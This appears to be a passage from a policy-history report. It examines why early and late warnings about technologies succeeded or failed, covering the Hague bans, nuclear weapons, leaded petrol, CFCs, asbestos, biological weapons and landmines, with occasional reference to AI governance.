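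The ban had thus failed because of airships, before aeroplanes became a serious weapon. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, and in 1907 the military value of aeroplanes was still uncertain. By the time aeroplanes could carry bombs, no continental great power was bound by a ban on dropping them. Italy dropped bombs from aeroplanes in Libya in 1911. In August 1914 a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians. Scharre and Lamberth describe this as a breach of the Hague prohibitions, but the 1899 ban had expired and Germany had never joined the 1907 one. The remaining rule was a ban on bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means", which offered little protection to a fortress city like Liège.

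Royse concluded that no state in modern history had voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage, and that conferences succeed only when they ban what armies do not need. The record of 1899 supports him unusually well, because several military delegates openly said they were protecting military effectiveness. It is weaker evidence about the civilian delegates' motives, since many of them thought flying machines were a fantasy and had no military calculation to make.

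### The atomic bomb

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus. A single neutron can split a nucleus, which releases energy. If the split also releases neutrons that split other nuclei, the reaction can sustain itself. With two useful neutrons from each split, the number of splits doubles at every step, and after about eighty steps the reaction has split roughly a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb this takes less than a millionth of a second. In early 1939 physicists therefore most wanted to know how many neutrons each split released.

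Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, had thought of such a chain reaction in 1933 and feared that Germany would build a bomb with it. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was trying to count the neutrons, and raised the idea of withholding the results. In March, Szilard and Walter Zinn found in their own experiment in New York that each split nucleus released about two neutrons. Szilard then proposed that journals record the date a paper arrived, so its authors would get credit, but delay printing it. Enrico Fermi, who was doing similar work in New York, disliked secrecy but went along. *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, agreed to hold the papers, and leading British physicists were sympathetic.

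The Paris group refused to withhold its results. It had already published evidence in March that splitting uranium releases neutrons, had heard little from Szilard for two months, and believed that the American press had already revealed the secret. The Americans then published as well. On 22 April *Nature* printed the Paris group's estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split, which was too high but showed that a chain reaction was plausible. Within days, two groups of German scientists alerted their government, and one told the army that the first country to use the new explosive would have an unsurpassable advantage. The British government began looking into uranium supplies.

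Szilard's appeal for secrecy was not a warning by the definition used here, because he made it privately. A public appeal would have defeated its purpose. But it came before any marker of entrenchment was present, and it failed because it needed every laboratory to agree and one refused. The biologists who held to a moratorium in 1974 had a common funder and could do other work in the meantime. The physicists had no common funder, and the Paris group was asked to give up its lead in a race for priority on the basis of a few letters and telegrams.

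Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites a study by Katja Grace that concludes Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best, though they probably contributed to later censorship. By 1940 American journals were holding back papers on fission. Fermi's finding that pure graphite would work in a reactor stayed secret, while German physicists, misled by impure graphite, chose heavy water, which was much scarcer. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British work on fission had vanished from the journals, and he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union should build a bomb.

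After the appeal for secrecy failed, Szilard turned to the American government. He drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939 and an adviser delivered to President Roosevelt in October. Einstein told Roosevelt that a chain reaction might lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. He asked the government to stay in touch with the physicists, help find money for their experiments and secure a supply of uranium, and he proposed no limits.

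Roosevelt set up a committee, whose first grant was $6,000. The work went slowly until the summer of 1941, when a British study concluded that a bomb could be built in time to affect the war. Einstein's letter was therefore one of several causes of the American programme, and perhaps not the most important.

The British study grew out of another warning. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, told the British government that a few pounds (an underestimate) of a rare form of uranium would make a bomb. They foresaw that the radiation would kill civilians and thought this might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use. But they thought no shelter could protect a city against it, and that the only effective reply to a German bomb would be the threat of using one in return. So they urged Britain to start production as soon as possible, even if it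 never meant to attack with the bomb.

If an enemy may be building a weapon and nobody can stop him or defend against it, a warning about the weapon becomes a reason to build it first, and the more destructive the weapon, the stronger that reason. A government that was not expecting war could have drawn a different conclusion from the same facts. Decades later, warnings about advanced AI similarly helped motivate people to found some of the laboratories that build it.

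The argument depended on a German bomb programme that hardly existed. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time for the war and stopped treating it as a priority. Allied intelligence officers found evidence of this in late 1944, but by then the American programme could continue without a German threat to justify it. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left it for reasons of conscience. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb.

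On 11 June 1945 a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, sent the Secretary of War a report on how to use the bomb. They argued that the United States could keep its monopoly for only a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed to prevent one. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before observers from many countries. Within a week a panel of four senior physicists, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, told the government they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

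The Franck Report of June 1945 was a late warning, even though nobody had yet tested an atomic bomb. By then the US government had spent almost $2 billion, its factories employed tens of thousands of people, and a bomber group had been training to drop the weapon since December 1944. Franck's committee correctly predicted that the American monopoly would be short, and it lasted four years.

In 1946 the US government took up their larger aim, international control, and proposed that an international authority own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. Hatz cites research by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues concluding that the Soviet government rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and its scientists would still have known how to make more.

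### The hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy nuclei, while a hydrogen bomb fuses light ones and can be made almost as powerful as its designers like. American physicists had discussed the hydrogen bomb since 1942, but in 1949 they did not know how to make it work. Their favoured design used an atomic bomb to ignite liquid hydrogen, and calculations in 1950 indicated that the fuel would probably not keep burning.

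The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists, officials and members of Congress responded by calling for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, for an opinion. The committee met at the end of October, and all eight members present advised against the programme.

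In 1949, the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission gave a concerted effort to build the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of success within five years. Its members objected that a weapon with no upper limit on its power would be useful mainly for killing civilians, and that the American stock of atomic bombs was already enough to answer a Soviet attack. Six members thought the United States should never build it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to pledge not to develop it, and argued that states could detect any serious violation because the weapon would need a test.

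Three of the five commissioners opposed a crash programme. The military chiefs told the president that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the bomb if the United States did not. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three advisers on the question for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Soviet Union could build the weapon, heard that it could, and decided to go ahead. Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a workable design a year later. The first full test, in November 1952, was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

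This was an early warning by all three markers. The hydrogen bomb had no industry and no users, and no force had trained with it or bought equipment for it. Yet the armed forces already wanted it badly, because they had built their strategy on atomic bombs and saw the hydrogen bomb as a larger version of them. The warning came late if the technology is defined as nuclear weapons in general. The three markers measure dependence on a technology that people already have, so they do not measure demand for one that does not exist yet.

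Truman's advisers had described the weapon's effects accurately. He rejected their advice because of what the Soviet Union might do, not because he thought it was unproven.

Whether he was right about that is still in dispute. Soviet scientists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since the 1940s, and Andrei Sakharov, one of its designers, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that the United States could have waited. The Soviet Union did not test a design comparable to the American one until November 1955. York reasoned that if the United States had begun its programme only after a Soviet test, it would have been behind briefly at most, and would have had hundreds of atomic bombs to deter an attack. His argument seems stronger on risk because it does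 not depend on Soviet goodwill. But it relies on hindsight, since Truman could not have known how long the Soviet programme would take.

### Does rivalry defeat early warnings?

The warnings failed at different steps:

| Warning | Timing | Step at which it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gas shells, 1899 | Early | Armies evaded the ban in war, then ignored it |
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Early | The ban expired after five years |
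| Bombs from balloons, 1907 | Late | Most great powers did not ratify the renewal |
| Secrecy about chain reactions, 1939 | Early, but private | One laboratory refused |
| Einstein's letter, 1939 | Early | It asked for research, not a limit |
| Franck Report, 1945 | Late | Officials rejected the advice |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Early | The president rejected the advice |

Rivalry between states played a part in all of these failures except the one in Paris, where the rivalry was between laboratories. Rival states can still agree on limits, however. The United States and the Soviet Union had raced each other to the hydrogen bomb and were still rivals when they agreed to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Scharre and Lamberth see one advantage in a world with two dominant powers, since an agreement then needs the consent of fewer states.

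Being able to detect cheating helps, but it was not enough in 1950, even though Fermi and Rabi had explained how a ban could be checked. Leaders' beliefs about the weapon seem to have mattered more. Both superpowers had better ways than orbital bombs to deliver a warhead, while Truman's military advisers thought falling behind on the hydrogen bomb could be disastrous.

This explanation becomes circular if we judge a weapon's value by whether states gave it up. We need evidence of what leaders believed the weapon was worth beforehand, which can differ a good deal from what it turned out to be worth. When armies broke the ban on gas in 1915, they hoped it would end the stalemate, but it had little effect on the war.

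The space treaty has also had an easier test than the gas declaration. Germany broke the declaration during a long war between great powers, whereas the superpowers never fought each other directly after promising to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit.

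## When have limits come after a technology was entrenched?

Governments have limited several technologies that already had large industries, mass users or a place in military arsenals. These technologies include leaded petrol, CFCs (gases used in refrigerators and aerosols), asbestos, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines. Leaded petrol is the most useful case for judging whether timing matters, because experts warned about it when sales were beginning and again forty years later, when most cars ran on it.

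### Leaded petrol in the 1920s

Early car engines often knocked, meaning part of the fuel ignited too soon and wasted power. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors (GM), found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon of petrol stopped this. A penny's worth treated a gallon, according to *ETHYL*, a history of the additive (Kovarik, 2005). Midgley calculated that GM could capture a fifth of the petrol market and earn about $36 million a year.

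The first official warning about leaded gasoline came in October 1922, before sales began in February 1923. William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. An official there proposed experiments. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* reports, from government files, that the director responsible objected that they might take a year, and that ordinary use would show whether there was any danger. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, then asked the companies whether they had considered public health. Midgley replied that nobody had collected any experimental data, but that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead.

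GM paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. Successive contracts gave the companies more control over the results. Eventually the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and its partners founded in 1924 to sell the additive, could veto publication.

In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers who made petrol's lead additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within days, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. (Kovarik counts seven deaths there.) Workers had also died at GM and DuPont sites. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned the sale of leaded petrol. On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought industry, labour and public health experts to Washington for a one-day conference. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, described Collingridge's dilemma 55 years before Collingridge's book when he predicted that lead poisoning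 would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed.

The Ethyl Corporation suspended production and sales while a committee of medical scientists investigated. The committee had seven months and studied 252 men, comparing drivers and garage workers who handled leaded petrol with others who did not, and with factory workers exposed to lead dust. According to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*, an online chemistry text, the decision rested on physical examinations because no blood-lead test was available. Doctors saw damaged red blood cells in many of the men but did not recognise them as a warning sign. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer use might reveal chronic disease and urged the government to pay for further research, which never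 happened. The Ethyl Corporation agreed to a maximum dose of lead per gallon recommended by the Public Health Service, and sales resumed. New York City's ban lasted a little over three years. By the mid-1930s at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained lead.

### Why the first warning failed

None of the three markers was firmly present in 1925. Leaded petrol had been on sale for 27 months and more than 10,000 filling stations had stocked it, but production stopped for nine months and cars ran on other fuel. The warning was therefore early. It led to binding limits in several cities and states, but the limits did not last.

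The committee rejected a national ban for lack of proof, the reason Collingridge's argument predicts. The deaths showed that concentrated tetraethyl lead could kill factory workers, but a seven-month study was too short to show what tiny amounts in street air would do to the public over decades. Most of the public health experts at the conference thought it unfair to ban a product without evidence that it had harmed its users, while Henderson and his allies wanted the companies to prove that it was safe. Neither side could prove its case, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose.

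The companies also shaped what people knew. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who publicly vouched for the product, was a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation. He privately admitted agreeing with a colleague that lead did not belong in the human body. For about forty years after 1926, the industry paid for nearly all research on the additive. Its chief scientist was Robert Kehoe, whom Collingridge cited as an authority who dominated a field. Kehoe compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that lead in the body was natural and harmless at low levels. When critics pointed out that the comparison group had also been exposed, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village, found lead in them too, and drew the same conclusion.

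Alternatives to lead existed, although historians once accepted the industry's claim that they did not. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting on petrol containing 30 per cent alcohol and praised the fuel, but in April 1925 he told chemists that science knew of no substitute for lead. Kovarik shows that a Commerce Department study printed a week before the conference listed about two dozen countries where alcohol blends were routinely used. The conference organisers still dropped alternatives from the agenda. Alcohol blends would probably have been less convenient and less profitable, since no single company could control them, but they required no new invention.

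Although the technology was young, the companies behind it were among the most powerful in the country. They could fund the research, and they had a strong reason to keep the only profitable solution to a problem that their car engines had created.

### Leaded petrol after 1965

The second warning came from Clair Patterson, a geologist at the California Institute of Technology. He was measuring lead in rocks to find the age of the Earth, and stray lead kept contaminating his samples. He traced it to human activity, and learned from Greenland ice cores how lead in the air had risen over time. In 1965 he argued that people carried hundreds of times more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors, so Kehoe's "normal" levels were not natural. Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind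 give way'* reports that the Public Health Service then did not renew Patterson's contract, the American Petroleum Institute ended its own, and trustees of his university asked for his dismissal.

By the early 1970s, American cars were emitting about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year, and oil companies had built their refineries around the lead additive. But GM, which had introduced leaded petrol, had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required much cleaner exhausts, and GM decided to fit catalytic converters, which use a platinum surface to turn pollutants into less harmful gases. Lead coats the platinum and stops it working, so GM now needed lead to be removed from petrol.

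The new cars needed unleaded petrol, but filling stations had no reason to stock it until enough people owned one. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) solved this by requiring large stations to sell at least one unleaded grade from July 1974. In late 1973 it also limited the lead in all petrol, because its medical officers feared that somebody might invent a converter that tolerated lead. The limit would fall in steps to 0.5 grams per gallon.

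The additive makers sued. They argued that harm was unproven, since nobody had been poisoned by lead in the air, and that control was too expensive, since removing the lead would waste huge amounts of oil. A newspaper advertisement put the loss at a million barrels a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000. The makers won at first, but in 1976 an appeals court upheld the rule, finding that regulators could act before harm was certain.

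Blood tests then settled most of the scientific question. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. *Lead in petrol* (1990), a review in a World Health Organization journal, also found that the two declined closely together. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth had lower intelligence scores. Industry scientists attacked his work, and his account of the dispute is that of a participant. However, later studies in several countries found the same effect at ever lower doses. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limit. After seeing the blood data, the EPA instead cut it to 0.1 grams per gallon from 1986.

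The influence of converters is hard to separate from that of medical evidence in the United States, but easier to separate in Germany. On scientific advice, and with no plan for converters, Germany cut the lead allowed in petrol from the usual 0.6 grams per litre to 0.4 in 1972 and 0.15 in 1976. Medical concern was therefore enough for a 75 per cent reduction. Germany sought to eliminate lead only later, when it wanted converters to protect its forests from air pollution. It joined Britain, where a public campaign over children's health had persuaded the government in 1983. The policy scholar Nigel Haigh, in a contribution to Needleman and Gee's chapter, doubts that the European rules of 1985 would have passed so quickly without both concerns.

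The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1995, seventy years after the Washington conference. UNEP's press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) records that 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002 and that Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021. It cites an estimate that the phase-out prevents 1.2 million early deaths and saves $2.45 trillion a year. Such savings estimates depend heavily on how economists value lives and lost intelligence, but exposure clearly fell. In the late 1970s, 78 per cent of American children aged one to five had at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and by the early 1990s 4 per cent did. Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel in many countries, partly because for decades no approved substitute suited all their engines.

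### CFCs

Midgley also led the development of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928. They don't burn, aren't toxic in ordinary use and hardly react with anything, which made them well suited to refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained in *Nature* why this stability was a danger. CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom then destroys thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields living things from ultraviolet light.

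The warning that CFCs could destroy ozone came late, when manufacturers were already making over 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main CFCs. But the evidence was as weak as for many early warnings, because nobody had yet observed any ozone loss. Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use and were easy to change. Consumers bought fewer CFC sprays, manufacturers switched to cheaper propellants or pumps, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted them.

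Refrigeration, foam and electronics had no such easy replacement, and progress stopped. According to *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by the campaign group Greenpeace, the largest producer suspended its research on alternatives in the early 1980s because it expected no political pressure. Governments were reluctant to make rules before a substitute existed, but nobody would pay more for one unless there were rules.

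In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third or more. In September 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve production of the main CFCs over about a decade. *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology of the negotiations, shows that a scientific conference did not confirm the cause of the Antarctic loss until two months later. Negotiators therefore agreed to the limits when they had measurements of the loss and strongly suspected its cause, but did not yet have proof.

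The largest change came in March 1988, when DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available. Within the previous three weeks, its chairman had refused a request from three senators to stop, and an international panel had then reported ozone losses of 1.7 to 3 per cent over the northern hemisphere. Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that DuPont now considered the new treaty too weak. Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* valued the CFC market at $2.7 billion a year and reported that replacements for the main uses were at least five years away.

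*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont acted largely in its own interest, because CFCs were becoming less profitable and an international ban would open a market for more expensive chemicals that few companies could make. DuPont cited the new science, and the timing supports that explanation too. Both explanations could be true, since a company can accept inconvenient evidence more readily when doing so costs it little. Falkner (2005) adds that the 1987 agreement was only a partial solution, and that the pace of the final phase-out depended on how quickly the companies that used CFCs could convert their products.

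In November 1992 governments moved the phase-out in developed countries forward to 1 January 1996 (*Producers of CFC alternatives gear up for 1996 phaseout*). Developing countries had until 2010 and received money to help them switch. The ban in rich countries took effect just over 21 years after the warning. CHE (2013), a set of slides from an American environmental health network, cites United Nations estimates that the controls avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. The delay still caused lasting damage, because CFCs stay in the air for decades, and scientists do not expect Antarctic ozone to recover until about the 2060s. Some replacements were also strong greenhouse gases, which governments agreed to cut in a further amendment in 2016.

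### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat and strengthens cement. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust harmed workers and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. The warning came early, while the industry was still small, but it led to no rule for 33 years.

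In 1930 another British inspector found scarred lungs in about two thirds of long-serving workers at an asbestos factory, and the government required dust controls the next year. The controls covered only certain manufacturing processes, not the builders and insulation workers who handled far more of the material. Richard Doll showed in 1955 that long-serving asbestos workers had about ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that has few other causes. Some of their patients had only lived near asbestos mines.

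World asbestos production nonetheless kept growing until the late 1970s, when it approached 5 million tonnes a year. Mesothelioma usually appears twenty to fifty years after exposure, so the deaths in any year reflected the much smaller industry of decades before. Britain banned the most dangerous types in 1985 and the last type in 1999, 101 years after Deane's report, and the European Union's ban took full effect in 2005. By then use had been falling for years, and manufacturers could replace it with glass, cellulose and synthetic fibres.

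In the United States, the EPA banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a federal court struck down most of the rule two years later. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous but found that the EPA had not shown that its rule was the least burdensome way to control the risk. Collingridge's argument predicts this objection when a warning comes late. The EPA did not ban the last type still in commercial use in the country until 2024. Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil still mine asbestos.

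The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A Dutch study estimated that a ban in 1965, when the link to mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have avoided about 34,000 victims and €19 billion in building and compensation costs. Around 2000, researchers expected past exposure to cause 250,000 to 400,000 cancers in western Europe over the following 35 years.

### Biological weapons

The United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War and had stocks of several agents by the 1960s. Scientists campaigned against them, and in 1967 about 5,000 signed a petition asking President Johnson to review the country's chemical and biological weapons policy. President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. Over the next few years the army destroyed its stocks, and part of its main research centre became a cancer laboratory.

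The army had made and stored biological weapons, so this was arguably a late case, but its forces did not rely on them much. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather, and can infect the attacker's own side. Nixon's advisers thought nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. They also saw that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would help weaker countries more than the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some ability to produce the weapons, but they lost the argument.

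The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. Britain had proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical weapons, which armies valued more. States did not sign a ban on possessing chemical weapons until 1993.

The convention has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme behind Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation set up in the 1970s that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The Soviet Union had broken its limit for about twenty years, while the United States kept to its own.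 The Soviet leaders evidently valued the weapons more than Nixon's advisers did, or did not believe that the Americans had stopped.

### Anti-personnel mines

Anti-personnel mines explode when a person steps on or near them, and they can stay active for decades after a war. By the early 1990s, more than fifty countries had made them and most armies had trained with them. A coalition of charities began campaigning for a ban in 1992. The International Committee of the Red Cross estimated that mines killed or injured about 24,000 people a year, most of them civilians. In 1996 it published a study by military experts who found that mines had rarely been decisive in war. That year, fifteen retired American commanders publicly supported a ban.

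In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa. It prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, but allows anti-vehicle mines and mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. The treaty came five years after the campaign began, which was very fast for a weapon in such wide use, partly because the negotiators went ahead without the states that objected most. The United States stayed out, mainly because of its commitments in South Korea. China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas also stayed out, and several of them had large stocks or tense land borders.

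Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed how Russia's neighbours valued mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. In July 2025 Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension and does not let a withdrawal take effect while the state is at war. Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay. Mines injured civilians as seriously as before, but the states that left now gave more weight to a possible invasion.

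### The conditions for a late limit

| Technology | Warning and main limit | Substitute | Evidence of harm | Military value when the limit came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1965; US limit 1973 | Unleaded petrol | Blood tests, mostly after the first limit | Low for cars |
| CFCs | 1974; treaty 1987 | In development | Ozone hole | Low |
| Asbestos | 1898; full UK ban 1999 | Other fibres | Mesothelioma and lung disease | Low |
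| Biological weapons | 1960s; treaty 1972 | Nuclear weapons | Little public evidence | Low for the United States |
| Anti-personnel mines | 1992; treaty 1997 | Other munitions | Civilian casualties | Modest, now rising |

By the time limits came, all five technologies had a substitute or the prospect of one. Having a substitute was not enough by itself, since alcohol blends were available in 1925 and did not stop leaded petrol. It also mattered who would profit from the change. GM made money from lead in 1925 but needed unleaded petrol in 1970. DuPont, which made both leaded petrol additives and CFCs, resisted limits on the additives throughout. Needleman recalled a DuPont representative telling him that the company would not spend $100 million on a safer additive because its economists expected petrol sales to level off. DuPont did invest in CFC substitutes, whose market was expected to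 grow.

Measurable harm did most to bring about limits when people could see it soon after exposure or could link it to one cause. Blood lead levels fell within a few years of reductions in leaded petrol, and surgeons could recognise a landmine injury at once. Asbestos caused a distinctive disease, but it appeared so long after exposure that the industry had grown many times larger before the deaths became obvious. Biological weapons show that governments can act without such evidence when they have little use for the technology they are giving up.

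The evidence that having few producers makes late limits easier is weaker. It did make the CFC talks easier, because an agreement that suited a few chemical companies covered most of the world's output. But only a handful of companies made the lead additive, and for forty years that let them pay for almost all the research and take a common position. Having few producers seems to speed up whichever outcome they prefer.

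Every limit applied to a technology with little military value, and two of the weapons limits weakened where states saw more value in the weapons. The Soviet Union secretly kept germ weapons that Nixon's advisers thought nearly useless, and states close to Russia took back mines that they had given up in peacetime. Military value rarely weakens limits on consumer products, because armed forces can usually get an exemption. Many armed forces kept using halons, fire-fighting gases related to CFCs, in aircraft and tanks after rich countries ended new production.

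Even with these conditions in place, limits came slowly. The legal scholar Edward Parson writes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that control usually lags behind deployment and then catches up. A ban also does not remove what people have already released or built. Lead remains in city soil and asbestos in older buildings, and clearance teams are still removing mines laid before the treaty.

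## Does timing itself matter, or something that goes with it?

The cases so far are famous ones, which are a poor guide to how often early warnings succeed. The appendix to Scharre and Lamberth's paper lists 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. It records the weapon, date, type of rule, legal status and motive for each, and whether the attempt worked. Scharre and Lamberth count an attempt as having worked if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used.

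### Counting the attempts at arms control

Scharre and Lamberth wanted to know why some attempts at control succeed, so they listed weapons that somebody had tried to control rather than a random sample. They point out that states mostly compete without trying to control the weapons. Their list omits the 1949 advice against the hydrogen bomb and the Franck Report. They also judged the outcomes themselves, sometimes generously. They call the Biological Weapons Convention "generally successful, with some exceptions", although the Soviet Union broke it for about twenty years.

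The list does not record timing, but the case histories in the same paper are detailed enough to add it. An attempt counts as pre-emptive here if armed forces were not yet regularly using the banned weapon, or not yet using it in the banned place. Ten attempts qualify: the rules against gas shells, bombs from balloons and the bombing of undefended towns; the treaties that kept weapons out of Antarctica, orbit, the Moon and the seabed; and the bans on blinding lasers, on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot find, and on altering the environment as a method of war. Of the other 34, three are ancient rules whose effect nobody knows, which leaves 31 for comparison.

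| Outcome | Pre-emptive attempts (10) | Later attempts (31) |
|---|---|---|
| Held, wholly or largely | 7 (70%) | 19 (61%) |
| Held for a time or in part | 1 (10%) | 8 (26%) |
| Failed | 2 (20%) | 4 (13%) |

Pre-emptive attempts held slightly more often than later ones, but one more failure among the ten pre-emptive attempts would have removed the difference. Six of the later attempts were tacit or not legally binding, so they are not limits in the sense used here. Excluding them lowers the share of later attempts that held only to 60 per cent. None of the six failed outright, which fits Scharre and Lamberth's view that legal status has little bearing on success. But tacit understandings that fail leave little record, so historians may have missed some.

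The result depends more on how one defines the technology. The rules for Antarctica, orbit, the Moon and the seabed kept existing weapons out of new places. If the technology is the nuclear warhead rather than the orbital bomb, these four attempts came late. On that definition, 3 of 6 pre-emptive attempts held (50%), against 23 of 35 later ones (66%), which reverses the result. The environmental convention of 1976 is also doubtful as a pre-emptive case, because American aircraft had seeded clouds over Indochina from 1967 to 1972 to lengthen the monsoon.

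The dates of the attempts also muddle the comparison. The three pre-emptive attempts that did not hold were made in 1899 and 1907, and a world war began soon afterwards. The seven that held were all made in 1959 or later, and no war between great powers has tested any of them.

### Value, clarity and the number of states

Scharre and Lamberth explain whether limits on a weapon succeed or fail by their desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how horrible states find the weapon, weighed against the military value they see in it. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important part of this calculation. States may find a weapon horrible because of the injuries it causes, or because it kills civilians indiscriminately, upsets the political order, or makes a crisis more dangerous. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether forces can obey it in practice,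 whether others can see a violation, and how many states must agree. In this account, time matters because it changes desirability and feasibility.

Poison gas shows how other factors can outweigh timing. The 1899 ban on gas shells came before any army had them, and it failed. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 came after armies had fired gas at each other for years. By the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Apart from a few isolated incidents, they did not use it in battle, although the German government was murdering prisoners in gas chambers. Commanders now knew that gas would not decide the war and that an enemy would reply in kind. A rule of "no gas" also left nothing to interpret, and either side would have noticed at once if the other broke it.

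Limits on submarines fared worse, and early and late attempts failed for much the same reasons. At The Hague in 1899 Russia proposed a ban, and the delegates voted it down, though many thought submarines would be useful only for defending coasts. Britain proposed a ban again in 1921, after German submarines had sunk much of its merchant fleet, and France and others refused. Governments settled for rules that required a submarine to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to see its crew to safety. But a submarine that surfaces to give a warning loses the protection of being underwater, and it has no room for another ship's crew. The rules collapsed within weeks or months in both world wars.

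The most surprising late success was in Japan. Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried guns when they invaded Korea in 1592. After 1603 the Tokugawa shogunate, which had ended decades of civil war, moved the gunsmiths to one city, put them on salary and ordered very few guns. Japan's armies went back to swords for about 250 years. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to the absence of enemies. Henry VIII of England had restricted guns to the rich in 1523, but when he went to war with France twenty years later he allowed them to every male aged 16 or over. A weapon's value depends on who else has it and how likely a war is, so it can fall as well as rise.

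Military value does not explain everything. Expanding bullets, which flatten inside the body, stop a person more reliably than ordinary ones, and many police forces prefer them. British troops had used them in colonial wars before the Hague conference banned them in 1899. Armies have still mostly kept to the ban for more than a century. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to precedent, since the ban built on an 1868 agreement against exploding bullets.

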